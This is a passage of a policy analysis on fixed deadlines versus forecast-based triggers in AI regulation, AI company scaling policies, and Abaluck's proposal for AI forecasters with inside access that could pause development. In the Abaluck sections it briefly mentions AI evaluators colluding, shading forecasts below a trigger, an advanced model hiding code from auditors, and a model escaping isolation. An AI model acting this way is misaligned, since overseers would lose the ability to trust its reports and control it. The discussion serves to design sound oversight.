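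### Which risks moved

The EU and the two companies both ended up with fixed dates, but they started from different rules, so different people bear the risk.

| | AI Act's high-risk duties | OpenAI's payments to Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding that used to matter | The Commission confirms that support is ready | The panel verifies AGI |
| New date compared with the old rule | The same or later | Later if AGI comes by 2030, otherwise earlier |
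| If the event comes early | Firms get more time, and people wait longer for protection | OpenAI keeps paying, and Microsoft gains |
| If the event comes late | Firms must comply without support, as before | OpenAI stops paying sooner, and Microsoft loses |

OpenAI and Microsoft negotiated their fixed date, and either could have refused it. OpenAI accepted the risk of paying after AGI, and Microsoft accepted the risk that AGI would take decades. Each had its own lawyers and forecasts and could ask for something in return. The people whom the AI Act protects couldn't negotiate its dates in the same way. They lost the chance of the Act's rules applying earlier, and the firms that gained time didn't have to compensate them.

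A bad date would also have different consequences in the two cases. OpenAI and Microsoft changed their terms twice in six months, so a badly wrong date would probably lead to another negotiation. The EU took eight months to get from the Commission's proposal to a regulation in force, and finished less than a week before its deadline. Because the EU revises its rules more slowly, it had more reason to build in some flexibility, yet its legislators chose the version with none. Their choice is easier to defend because the possible delay was short, and because the flexible version would have made firms plan around a decision the Commission could make at almost any time.

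With fixed dates, the Commission also no longer has to confirm publicly that firms have the standards and guidelines they need, and OpenAI no longer has to submit a claim of AGI to anyone under the contract. The EU could still require the Commission to report in June 2027 on which standards and guidelines are ready, without changing any deadline. Firms would then have six months to prepare for any gaps, and legislators would have evidence on whether another postponement was justified.

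## Evaluation intervals and probability triggers in AI safety frameworks

OpenAI and Microsoft tied their contract to AGI, a single event that was hard to define. AI companies' safety frameworks mostly use narrower events. They consist largely of if-then commitments, which require a company to have certain safeguards in place if testers find that a model has a particular dangerous capability. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon, the company must have stronger protection against misuse and theft.

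An if-then commitment doesn't require anyone to forecast when a model will gain the capability that triggers it. But companies test at intervals, and a model could gain the capability between tests. To detect this in time, a company still has to forecast how fast capabilities will grow, then either test often enough or leave a large enough safety margin between its warning threshold and the capability itself.

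### How Anthropic set its test interval

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to testing its Claude models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without better training methods. The three-month limit was for improvements that don't show up in that measure, such as better tools. Anthropic aimed to set its warning threshold at one-sixth of the level of effective compute that worried it.

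A model that just misses the alarm in one round may have four times the effective compute by the next, which still leaves it a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4) below the level of concern. Anthropic wanted this margin so that training could continue while the testers worked.

Anthropic didn't fully keep to the scheme. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late and that those in one domain weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin. Its techniques couldn't predict such a margin with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

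The version published that month lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical review of the new version, calls the change a weakening and recommends that Anthropic firmly commit to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the six months and the fourfold step. It also called for informal forecasts from staff of how much test results would improve before the next round. If staff couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, the company would act as though the model had crossed it. This default is valuable because it puts the burden of an inconclusive test on the company rather than the public.

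### How far capabilities grow between tests

Whether six months is too long depends on the growth rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) tracks the length of software task that AI models complete half the time. That length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, every 131 days since 2023 and about every 196 days since 2019. The growth between two tests is:

growth = 2^(interval ÷ doubling time)

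| Doubling time | Growth in 91 days | Growth in 183 days | A fourfold margin lasts | A sixfold margin lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 89 days | 2.0 times | 4.2 times | 178 days | 230 days |
| 131 days | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 262 days | 339 days |
| 196 days | 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 392 days | 507 days |

Suppose a company considers a model dangerous once it can do 40-hour tasks, and sets its alarm at 10 hours. If its best model falls just short of the alarm, its best model six months later could do tasks of about 42, 26 or 19 hours, depending on which of three estimates of the doubling time is used. The fourfold margin therefore lasts six months on the two slower estimates, but runs out five days early on the fastest.

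The fastest estimate uses the most recent models, so it probably deserves the most weight. But in March 2026 METR corrected a modelling assumption, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%. Growth over six months stays below fourfold if the doubling time is above 91.5 days, so the correction may make the margin sufficient. A company shouldn't rely on a margin if a three-day difference in doubling time determines whether it is sufficient.

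Testing and installing safeguards also take time:

longest safe interval = doubling time × log₂(margin) − testing time − time to install safeguards

With a doubling time of 89 days, a fourfold margin, one month of testing and two months for safeguards, the company has to test about every 88 days. That is close to the three-month interval that Anthropic abandoned. A company that stops training and deployment until the safeguards are ready can leave out the two months for safeguards and test every 148 days.

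This calculation doesn't show whether Anthropic's own margin was large enough, because a fourfold increase in effective compute doesn't necessarily quadruple the length of tasks. It also assumes smooth growth, but a new model can improve on its predecessor in one jump.

METR's tests can no longer reliably measure the strongest models. In May 2026 METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so a company using them couldn't tell a 20-hour model from a 40-hour one. Anthropic had a similar problem with its threshold for a model able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

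### Reports and dated goals in version 3

Two weeks later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced the old scheme. Its main calendar rule requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal models that could pose significant additional risks. If the company determines between reports that it has such an internal model, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination, so a slow determination delays the analysis.

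Anthropic also no longer promises to stop at a threshold regardless of what its competitors do. It commits to delaying development in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model but can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It may still choose to pause in other situations.

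One of the thresholds also depends partly on a forecast. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July, the threshold for automated AI research can be met if the company's staff "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. Double means two normal years of progress in one year, so if a normal year multiplies effective compute by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. The policy gives no probability for "expect", so one executive could read it as more likely than not and another as a serious possibility.

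Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of completed and changed targets, makes it possible to follow what happened to the dates:

| Goal | Original target | Status on 19 October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Study of an extremely secure research environment, first phase | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then broadly achieved |
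| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Declared complete on 8 July |
| Systematic checks that Claude follows its published principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired |
| Automated search for ways around safeguards that beats outside bounty hunters | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |
| Central records and AI analysis of internal development | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
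| Wide-ranging security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Still open |

These dates don't trigger anything. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that Anthropic calls them ambitious but achievable, not hard commitments, and says that missing them would "reflect poorly" on the company. Publishing the changes adds to this reputational pressure because readers can see which goals the company moved and why.

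The goals depend on a timing forecast. Anthropic considers it plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams, though "plausible" could mean a 5% chance or a 40% chance. It expects to have achieved most of the goals by then, but the security improvements aren't due until July 2027, so by its own forecast they could come several months too late.

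Anthropic used the same wording about early 2027 in May 2026, when that date was at least seven months away. By late October it was a little over two months away. If the forecast hasn't changed, the remaining goals have become more urgent. If it has, the Roadmap should state the new date, preferably with a probability.

Two other large developers also tie safeguards to capabilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and also during development for those with "Critical" capability. OpenAI runs its tests mainly for new models and significant changes rather than on a fixed schedule. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets an alert threshold meant to warn the company if a model might reach a critical capability before the next tests. In the 2024 version, the company aimed to test at every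 sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In the 2025 versions, it promises regular tests but omits those numbers, so outsiders can no longer calculate whether the alert threshold leaves enough margin for the interval between tests.

### Abaluck's forecasts with inside access

Even frequent tests show only what a model can already do. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), Yale economist Jason Abaluck argues that this evidence may come too late, because a dangerous change could first happen in a capability that nobody measures. He proposes a probability trigger instead.

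Under his plan, a government agency or its contractor would run several AI forecasting systems, called evaluators, with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. Each evaluator would independently forecast the probability of specified disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, assuming a company continued with its plans. If the headline probability crossed a set level, the company would have to pause developing more advanced models while human auditors examined the danger. It could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period.

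The evaluators would run in sealed computing environments and release only their probabilities and a confidential explanation for regulators. Otherwise, a Claude-based evaluator could give Anthropic access to OpenAI's code.

The forecasts have to be as precise as a betting contract. Abaluck's example is a forecast about a hypothetical GPT-7, conditional on OpenAI opening the model to outside software developers before 1 June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards. The forecast gives the probability that the model will be a substantial cause of an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least one million people by 1 June 2029.

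Abaluck analysed ForecastBench, a public set of forecasting questions, for evidence that AI systems can forecast well enough. ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. The best models of 2025–26 scored better than the best of 2024, and chance alone would produce such a difference about 1.3% of the time. The best models now appear to match the median member of the public but remain behind superforecasters.

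The comparison with humans is indirect, because people answered the questions only in July 2024. Abaluck linked the two periods through GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were both scored in six rounds, with GPT-4.1 a fairly steady 0.015 better. He accepts that the evaluators aren't ready to work alone and wants superforecasters to supplement them until they prove equally good. He thinks superforecasters who use model forecasts may do better still. Inside information might help the evaluators a great deal, but he hasn't tested that.

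### The threshold that nobody has set

Abaluck does not set a specific threshold. He considers a 10% risk of extinction within a year clearly unacceptable, but says a much lower risk could also justify a shutdown. *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policies with UK government guidance by the think tank IAPS, discusses a far stricter threshold. In its example, a model falls under Anthropic's fourth safety level if its risk before safeguards exceeds 0.01% a year, a thousandth of Abaluck's figure. IAPS suggests a threshold a hundred times lower than that for the third level.

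The cost–loss model would derive the threshold from the cost of a pause and the loss it prevents. If two people's estimates of either differ by a factor of a thousand, their thresholds will differ by about as much.

A threshold also needs a stated period. A steady risk of 10% a year is 5.1% over six months, 2.6% over three months and 0.9% over one month, so a 5% trigger would start a pause if the forecast covered six months but not if it covered three. Abaluck suggests that the headline figure might be the highest of the separate risks. If three independent disasters each have a 4% chance, this rule gives 4%, but the chance of at least one disaster is 11.5%, so using the combined probability would be safer.

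### Flood forecasts that release aid

Humanitarian organisations already use probability triggers. In forecast-based financing, a fund agrees in advance to release money when the forecast probability of a flood or storm passes a set level, so that help arrives before the disaster. *Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action* (2016) describes how Coughlan de Perez and colleagues chose such levels with the Uganda Red Cross. For each action, they asked how often the organisation was willing to act in vain, then used past forecasts to find a probability that kept false alarms within that limit.

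They also considered how long each action remains useful. If water purification tablets last a month, distributing them three weeks before a flood doesn't count as a false alarm.

Some false alarms are unavoidable, even when forecasts are perfectly calibrated. If half of all payments follow a 50% forecast of flooding and the other half follow an 80% forecast, no flood will follow 35% of the payments. Raising the trigger to 80% reduces this to 20%, but people then get no early help in the floods that were forecast at 50%.

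In July 2020, UN agencies sent about $53 each to more than 23,000 households along the Jamuna river in Bangladesh. They paid only after a longer-range forecast put the chance of a severe flood above 50% and a shorter-range forecast then confirmed the danger. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) found that recipients were 36% less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood. A peer-reviewed study by Gros and colleagues (2019) of Red Cross payments before the 2017 floods in Bangladesh also found better access to food, and less psychological distress.

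Neither study assigned the payments at random, so some of the difference may come from who received them. The studies are good evidence that early money helps, but both covered floods that did happen, so they don't measure the cost of false alarms. Cash sent ahead of a forecast flood still helps a poor family if the flood never comes, whereas most of the cost of an unnecessary pause in AI development would be wasted.

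### No track record for rare disasters

Evaluators have almost no past AI disasters to check their forecasts against. If they estimate a 0.01% chance of disaster each year, they would need 10,000 independent yearly forecasts to expect even one disaster.

A good Brier score on ordinary questions is weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate tiny probabilities, because errors in them hardly change the score. If the true probability is 0.01%, an evaluator who gives 1% is wrong by a factor of 100, but the expected score worsens by only about 0.0001 (0.0099²). The gap between the two models that Abaluck used to link his periods was 150 times as large.

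His reply is to test the evaluators on related events that happen more often, such as security incidents, release dates and the benchmark results of unreleased models. The evaluators could also forecast how much one AI system will speed up another's training. Anthropic reported a speedup of about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview on one such task, compared with 4 times for a skilled human. These tests would show whether inside access improves forecasts, and an evaluator that fails them shouldn't control a pause.

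Testing an evaluator's benchmark forecasts would leave part of the risk forecast untested. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can help make a pandemic weapon, a 2% chance that a capable group then tries, and a 10% chance that the group succeeds. Multiplying these gives 0.1%. Benchmark forecasts test only the first estimate, but a fivefold error in either of the others would change the result just as much.

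### Forecasts that keep crossing the line

A forecast that fluctuates around a threshold can start and stop a pause repeatedly. Suppose a company must pause whenever its monthly forecast of yearly risk exceeds 5%. If the true risk stays at 4.5% and each forecast has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the forecast will exceed 5% in 31% of months, and the company will face two or three separate pauses a year.

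Thermostats avoid this problem by using separate on and off levels. If a pause starts above 7% and ends below 4%, the chance of a mistaken pause falls to about 7% a year. But if the true risk rises to 6%, a forecast takes about six months on average to exceed 7%. Keeping the trigger at 5% and ending the pause only below 3% avoids that delay, but a mistaken pause would last 15 months on average. Abaluck's requirement that the risk stay down for a fixed period also prevents quick restarts, but it makes pauses longer.

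Better forecasts reduce both problems. Averaging the forecasts of four evaluators with independent errors halves the error. With a trigger of 6%, the averaged forecast would then start a mistaken pause in about one month in 740 if the true risk were 4.5%, and would exceed the trigger in 84% of months if the true risk were 6.5%. However, AI models often learn from similar data and may make the same mistakes, so averaging four evaluators could be little more accurate than using one.

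### Who gains from a lower number

A pause could cost a company billions, so the company has a strong reason to want a low forecast. Scoring rules do little to stop a forecaster from lowering its estimate to help the company. If an evaluator believes the probability is 5.5% but reports 4.9% to stay below a 5% trigger, its expected Brier score worsens by only 0.000036. Weather services have less of this problem because they gain nothing when a flood fund doesn't pay out.

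The company could also hide evidence. Abaluck proposes audits of the material evaluators receive, with penalties that include fines, loss of permission to train or deploy models, and criminal liability. To make it harder for AI systems to collude, he would use evaluators from different developers and not tell companies which ones. Using the median forecast would also help, because someone would have to corrupt three of five evaluators to control it. He concedes that nobody can entirely prevent an advanced model from hiding code, and wants evaluators to account for that possibility in their forecasts.

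If a company takes more safety precautions to keep its forecast low, the rule is working as intended. But the company might improve only what the evaluators can see, and test-based frameworks have a similar weakness.

### Forecasts that prevent their own outcome

If an evaluator warns of a disaster, a pause follows and no disaster happens, critics will call the warning a false alarm and supporters will say the pause worked. Abaluck's forecasts avoid part of this problem because they are conditional on the company continuing with its plans. If it pauses, nobody should count the forecast as wrong.

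But nobody can count it as right either. Evaluators can score only the forecasts too low to cause a pause, so a system that exaggerates high risks could keep an excellent record while causing repeated unnecessary pauses. Flood forecasts don't have this problem, because paying a family doesn't change the level of the river.

Regulators could recover some of the missing evidence by asking for each warning to come with a second forecast about something they can still observe. If an evaluator expects the next model to pass a dangerous biology test, auditors could let the company finish training that model in an isolated facility and then run the test. This would work for dangers that arise only when people outside the company can use the model, but it would be much too risky if the forecast disaster were the model escaping.

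## What a hedged forecast can justify in law and policy

Abaluck's trigger would stop a company's work because of a forecast that nobody can check against past disasters. Most legal uses of a forecast require less of it. For example, a legislature that only wants an agency to watch for an event can rely on a forecast far too vague to set a deadline.

### Six uses of a wide forecast

| Use | Example | What the forecast must provide | What makes the inference invalid |
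| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty to monitor | An agency reports on the technology every year | A chance of the event that isn't negligible | Nobody could detect the event, or nobody would act on the report |
| Review date | Parliament re-examines the law by end-2028 | A low chance that the event comes first | Legislators would keep the same rule whatever they learned |
| Reserve power | A minister may order safeguards after finding that the event has happened | Some chance that the event comes before a new law could | The statute doesn't define the event clearly |
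| Staged duty | Firms file plans by end-2028, run tests by end-2030 and comply fully by end-2034 | Several quantiles | The early stages are useless without the last one |
| Precautionary deadline at a stated quantile | Firms comply by end-2030, the 25% date | One reliable early quantile | The date depends on an unstated condition or pooling method |
| Irrevocable duty on one date | Grid operators dismantle a backup system by end-2034 | A narrow spread and a reliable figure for "never" | The forecast is wide and waiting is cheap |

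A duty to monitor is still justified in most cases where forecasters disagree. The event has a 25% chance of happening by end-2030 under the example distribution, and a 10% chance under forecaster B's, which spreads the probability over 40 years. Either probability justifies a yearly report if the event would matter much. An agency that checks every year learns of the event about six months late on average, while one that checks every five years learns of it about two and a half years late.

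A review is worth holding if legislators are likely to learn something before it. Two of the AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their medians by two to four years within nine months, so legislators reviewing a rule based on their work would probably have a new forecast to consider after only two years. Under the example distribution, the event has a 10% chance of coming before a review at the end of 2028.

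The shape of the distribution hardly matters for a reserve power. If a new law takes two years and a ministerial order takes three months, the power can shorten the period without protection by 21 months, whenever the event comes.

Staged duties let a drafter apply the quantile rule to each stage separately. Filing a plan is cheap, so filing late may be nine times as bad as filing early, and the rule then sets the date at end-2028. Full compliance is expensive, and if being late is only as bad as being early, the date is end-2034. But stages don't help if partial compliance protects nobody. For example, a firm that has replaced the encryption on only half the computers holding a secret file has done very little to protect it.

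A precautionary deadline depends only on the early part of the distribution, so the forecaster's opinion about 2050 doesn't matter. But the early part has to be right. For forecasters A and B, the 25% date was either October 2028 or mid-2032, depending only on how their answers were combined.

The case for an irrevocable duty often depends on the late part of a forecast, which is the hardest to test. Suppose that dismantling the backup system saves €1 billion if the new technology arrives by 2050 and loses €3 billion if it doesn't. With a 20% chance that it doesn't, the expected gain is €0.2 billion (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3). If that chance is really 30%, the expected loss is €0.2 billion. No track record could show by 2034 which figure was better, so the operators should keep the system until they know more, unless its upkeep is very expensive.

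### Predictions that US courts have upheld

American judges reviewing an agency's forecast examine whether the statute allows the agency to rely on it and whether the agency has explained its reasoning. They don't usually decide whether the forecast is correct.

The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told the boards that license power plants to assume that no long-lived waste would escape from a sealed underground repository, although no such repository existed. The Commission acknowledged that water could get in through geological faulting, a meteor strike or human intrusion, and called the evidence that it would find a suitable site "tentative but favorable". An appeals court rejected the assumption because it kept these uncertainties from affecting any licence.

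The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0. The Commission had made the assumption for a limited purpose and had published the uncertainties. The figure was also one line in a table that deliberately overstated other releases, for example by assuming that all radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before the repository closed. Finally, the Commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where judges should generally defer most.

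Nobody in the case seriously disputed that safe storage was the likelier outcome, so an agency whose central estimate is disputed can rely less on the judgment. The judgment also didn't depend on the prediction coming true. The Commission had assumed a repository in salt, but in 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which is made of volcanic ash, as the only site to investigate.

*Alaska Oil and Gas Association v. Pritzker* (2016), a Ninth Circuit case, concerned a forecast to 2095. The National Marine Fisheries Service had listed a population of bearded seals as threatened because it expected the sea ice they need for breeding to disappear from several areas by then. The trial judge considered predictions beyond 50 years too speculative. He wanted the agency to predict the fall in population, identify an extinction threshold and estimate the probability of reaching it within a specified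 time.

The appeals court reversed the lower court's decision. The statute protects a species that is "likely" to become endangered "within the foreseeable future", judged on the best available data. The agency interpreted "likely" as more likely than not, and the court held that the agency didn't have to calculate an "extinction date". The agency had compared climate models with observed ice, selected the models that performed reliably, and disclosed that projections after 2050 were more volatile.

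The case for listing the seals was stronger than the distant date suggests. Both sides accepted that the ice would melt but disagreed about how much, how fast and with what effect. The projections to 2050 already showed severe losses. AGI forecasters don't agree to the same extent, since some doubt AGI will arrive this century. The listing also took effect immediately, so the judgment doesn't show that a court would uphold a duty that begins in 2095.

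The polar bear listing used a horizon of only 45 years, according to the legal news site JD Supra, but judges later accepted the longer one. The Supreme Court declined to review the bearded seal decision, and the Ninth Circuit followed it in *Alaska Oil and Gas Ass'n v. Wilbur Ross* (2018), which concerned ringed seals and projections to 2100. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court again told judges to give agencies substantial deference in environmental reviews.

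### When the statute limits the choice

In *Nuclear Energy Institute v. EPA*, the court rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 10,000-year cutoff for radiation limits at Yucca Mountain, despite the deference courts give agencies. Congress had ordered the EPA to write limits "based upon and consistent with" the findings of the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy found no scientific basis for ending the limits at 10,000 years. It said the greatest danger might come after several hundred thousand years, and it thought most geological aspects of the site were predictable for about a million. The EPA chose 10,000 years anyway, citing other programmes that used the figure and doubts about longer projections.

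The D.C. Circuit (2004) struck down the cut-off. The agency had required calculations of later doses but applied no limit to them. The judges added that this "might be a very different case" if the agency had begun with the Academy's advice and adjusted it for policy reasons that the Academy hadn't considered.

EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) kept the annual dose limit of 15 millirem for the first 10,000 years and added a limit of 100 millirem a year from then until one million years. This let regulators set a looser limit for the less certain period instead of none.

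The judgment rests on an unusual statute, so it doesn't forbid round numbers in general. A legislature that tells a regulator to follow an expert panel should expect courts to enforce the instruction, and should say how far the regulator may depart from the panel's answer.

When an agency states the probability that a measure will meet its legal target, a court can decide whether that probability is high enough. In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Daley* (2000), the D.C. Circuit reviewed the 1999 summer flounder quota, which the agency gave an 18% chance of meeting its conservation target. The regulations required measures that would "assure" the target was met, and the court held that the quota needed at least a 50% chance. A higher quota generally makes the target less likely to be met, much as a later deadline makes it less likely that protection arrives in time.

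An agency may aim higher than that. The government set a 1994 flounder quota with an estimated 80% chance of staying within the target, according to the opinion on Justia. A trial judge replaced it with a higher quota that had a 59% chance. The appeals court reversed him, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Fishermen's Dock Coop., Inc. v. Brown* (1996) reports, and noted that he had relied partly on statistics he had taught himself for the case.

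But an agency can't always build caution into the forecast. In *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2023), the D.C. Circuit rejected an assessment that had used pessimistic assumptions to give endangered whales the benefit of the doubt. The court held that the statute required the agency to assess what was likely, not the worst case. A drafter who wants a precautionary deadline should therefore specify in the statute which quantile of the forecast sets the date. The agency can then make its best forecast and read the early date from it.

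The Yucca Mountain and 1999 flounder decisions both applied the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now interpret ambiguous statutes themselves, though earlier judgments that relied on *Chevron* remain in force. The change probably wouldn't have helped either agency, because both lost under the more lenient test.

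### Laws that wait for a finding

A reserve power or an event trigger raises a different legal problem, because an official decides when the law takes effect. The Supreme Court accepted such a law in *The Brig Aurora* (1813). Congress had let a ban on trade with Britain and France lapse in 1810, but it directed the president to proclaim when either country stopped violating America's neutral trade. The ban would then return against the other country unless that country also stopped within three months. President Madison proclaimed that France had complied. The *Aurora* then arrived in New Orleans with British goods, and officials seized them.

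The owner argued that Congress had handed its power to the president. The Court answered that Congress could revive a law conditionally. France had in fact continued to seize American ships, so the case also shows that a trigger can operate on a doubtful finding.

In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a tariff law that admitted sugar, coffee and several other goods free of duty. The president had to suspend the exemption for any country exporting these goods that he found charged "unreasonable" duties on American products, and rates Congress had already fixed would then apply. The Court treated him as an agent who established that the event on which Congress's decision depended had occurred. His finding still involved judgement, since "unreasonable" is much vaguer than a rate of duty.

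Modern US law is more permissive and lets Congress delegate a decision if it gives the official an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court applied this test again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). These cases support a statute that defines an event, fixes the consequence and names a public official to make the finding. The EU's legislators chose fixed dates instead of such findings, but they did so for predictability.

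None of these judgments concerned a trigger based on a forecast probability. An official can easily establish that a named panel's forecast has passed 25%. But if a private panel's number had automatic legal effect, opponents could argue that private forecasters were exercising public power. It would be safer for the agency to examine the panel's forecast and adopt it in its own name.

### What a "meaningful" warning requires

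US securities law gives the clearest test of whether a hedge is good enough. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 creates a safe harbour that protects companies already reporting to the securities regulator from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements. A company qualifies if it labels a statement as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the result materially different. It also qualifies if the investor can't prove that whoever made the statement actually knew it was false or misleading.

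Suppose a listed company expects to sell its first large quantum computer in 2029. A warning that "actual results may differ" could apply to any forecast, so it gives investors no information. A meaningful warning might be that the company hasn't yet corrected errors in a machine with more than 100 logical qubits, and that it depends on one supplier of cooling equipment.

In *Asher v. Baxter International* (2004), the Seventh Circuit said that a company's warnings could be adequate without naming the risk that eventually caused the forecast to fail. It still let the lawsuit continue because Baxter might have omitted the main risks it knew about when it made its forecast.

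A specific warning also fails if it describes an existing problem as a possibility. If the cooling supplier has already cancelled its contract, the company can't warn that it "may" lose the supplier. The D.C. Circuit applied this reasoning in *In re Harman International Industries* (2015), where investors alleged that Harman had warned of obsolete stock in general terms when its navigation devices were already becoming obsolete.

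The safe harbour excludes initial public offerings, so OpenAI couldn't rely on it if it put its March 2028 research target in the prospectus for its first share sale. Because the Act joins its tests with "or", several appeals courts have held, controversially, that a meaningful warning protects even someone who knew the forecast was false. Legal protection is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is credible.

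Drafters can still adopt the standard for specificity. Beside a statutory date, they could write, "This date assumes that no government slows development, and it rests on answers from April 2026." A court or a later legislature would then know exactly what to check. A note that "AI timelines are highly uncertain" would be useless, and a percentage alone wouldn't be enough, because neither shows what could make the forecast wrong.

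### The proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed the ban in a *New York Times* article that June. He believed that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off" (Fortune, 2025). According to Quartz, he also objected that the ban would take away the states' power to act and put no national policy in its place. He wanted Congress and the White House to create a federal transparency standard.

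The example distribution shows why a wide forecast counts against such a long ban. If the ban had begun on 1 January 2027, there would be a 57% chance that the event would come before the ban ended. On average, about three of the ten years would fall after the event. During those years, the ban would prevent states from responding to new harms.

The forecast doesn't determine a better end date. A three-year ban would reduce the chance of the event happening before the ban ends to 17.5%, but whether that is acceptable depends on how the burden of inconsistent state laws compares with the harm they would prevent. Amodei gave no probabilities, and if AI could change the world within two years, even a two-year ban might be too long. The objection is weaker under a slower forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so someone worried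 only about AGI might accept a ban that ended in 2035.

Supporters of the ban wanted to protect companies from inconsistent state laws and keep America competitive with China. Benj Edwards reports in the Ars Technica article *In 10 years, all bets are off* that Amodei was sympathetic to both aims. Supporters could add that Congress can repeal a ban at any time, so ten years is a maximum. That reply depends on Congress's ability to act quickly, and the states would be powerless while it deliberated.

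Other opponents of regulation questioned Amodei's motives. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* argues that Anthropic would face less competition if he got his way. An established company can afford compliance more easily than a new one. This is a good reason to examine his preferred transparency rules, but it doesn't make ten years a sensible period.

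On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Senators had reasons unrelated to timelines. The ban would have overridden laws already passed in dozens of states, and a bipartisan group of state attorneys general opposed it.

### Leicht's case for betting on predictions

Anton Leicht, in *Powerless Predictions*, complains that AI forecasts rarely influence policy. He describes one group that models AI progress in detail and another that lobbies governments, with almost nobody working out what the forecasts imply for the lobbying. He thinks this gap matters more in AI than elsewhere because political opportunities open suddenly, for instance after a serious misuse or the first visible job losses, and close quickly.

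Leicht's remedy is for each organisation to bet on one narrow prediction. If it expects job losses to come before catastrophic misuse, it should ally with trade unions, hire accordingly and prepare employment laws. If it is wrong, it may become nearly obsolete. Leicht accepts this because other organisations will have made different bets, and one of them should be ready.

He gives no figures for how much forecasting work reaches policymakers, and some of his examples don't support the case for better AI timelines. A forecast of AI capabilities wouldn't have predicted the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI, which was a political event. His criticism of laws that use fixed thresholds of computing power is stronger. Developers were finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power, so forecasters could have warned that such thresholds would become outdated.

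Legislatures also can't divide their preparations among several possible futures, as a group of lobbying organisations can. If five organisations each prepare for a different future and one of the five must occur, one organisation will be ready. But a country has only one statute on a subject at a time, so if that statute is written for one of five equally likely futures, there is an 80% chance that a different one will occur.

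Forecasters have their own reason to avoid binding dates. A deadline set at the 25% quantile should pass without the event three times out of four, even if the forecast is perfectly calibrated. As with *AI 2027* and the climate deadlines, people may count each missed date as a failed prophecy and trust the next warning less.

This worry is persuasive for dates that forecasters announce themselves, but much less so for the preparation Leicht wants. An organisation can draft a bill for an event with a 10% chance, and hardly anyone will notice if the bill is never needed. His bets are also often about which problem will come first, which doesn't require predicting a year. For binding deadlines, forecasters should publish probabilities, and legislators should publicly choose the date and explain their own reasoning about costs. If the date passes without the event, the legislators can defend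 it as a precaution they chose.

### A drafting checklist

The example below is a deadline for replacing vulnerable encryption. It uses the example distribution in place of a real forecast. The 25% date has to come from the forecast made on 1 January 2027, because a 25% date taken from the latest forecast would always stay in the future.

| Item | What the drafter should record | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
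| Event | Its definition, and who finds that it has happened | A quantum computer factors a 2048-bit RSA number within 24 hours, as found by the national standards institute |
| Forecast and its date | The source, conditions, pooling method and date of the answers | One forecaster, no conditions, no pooling, 1 January 2027 |
| Quantile | The accepted probability that the event comes before the deadline | 25%, which gives end-2030 |
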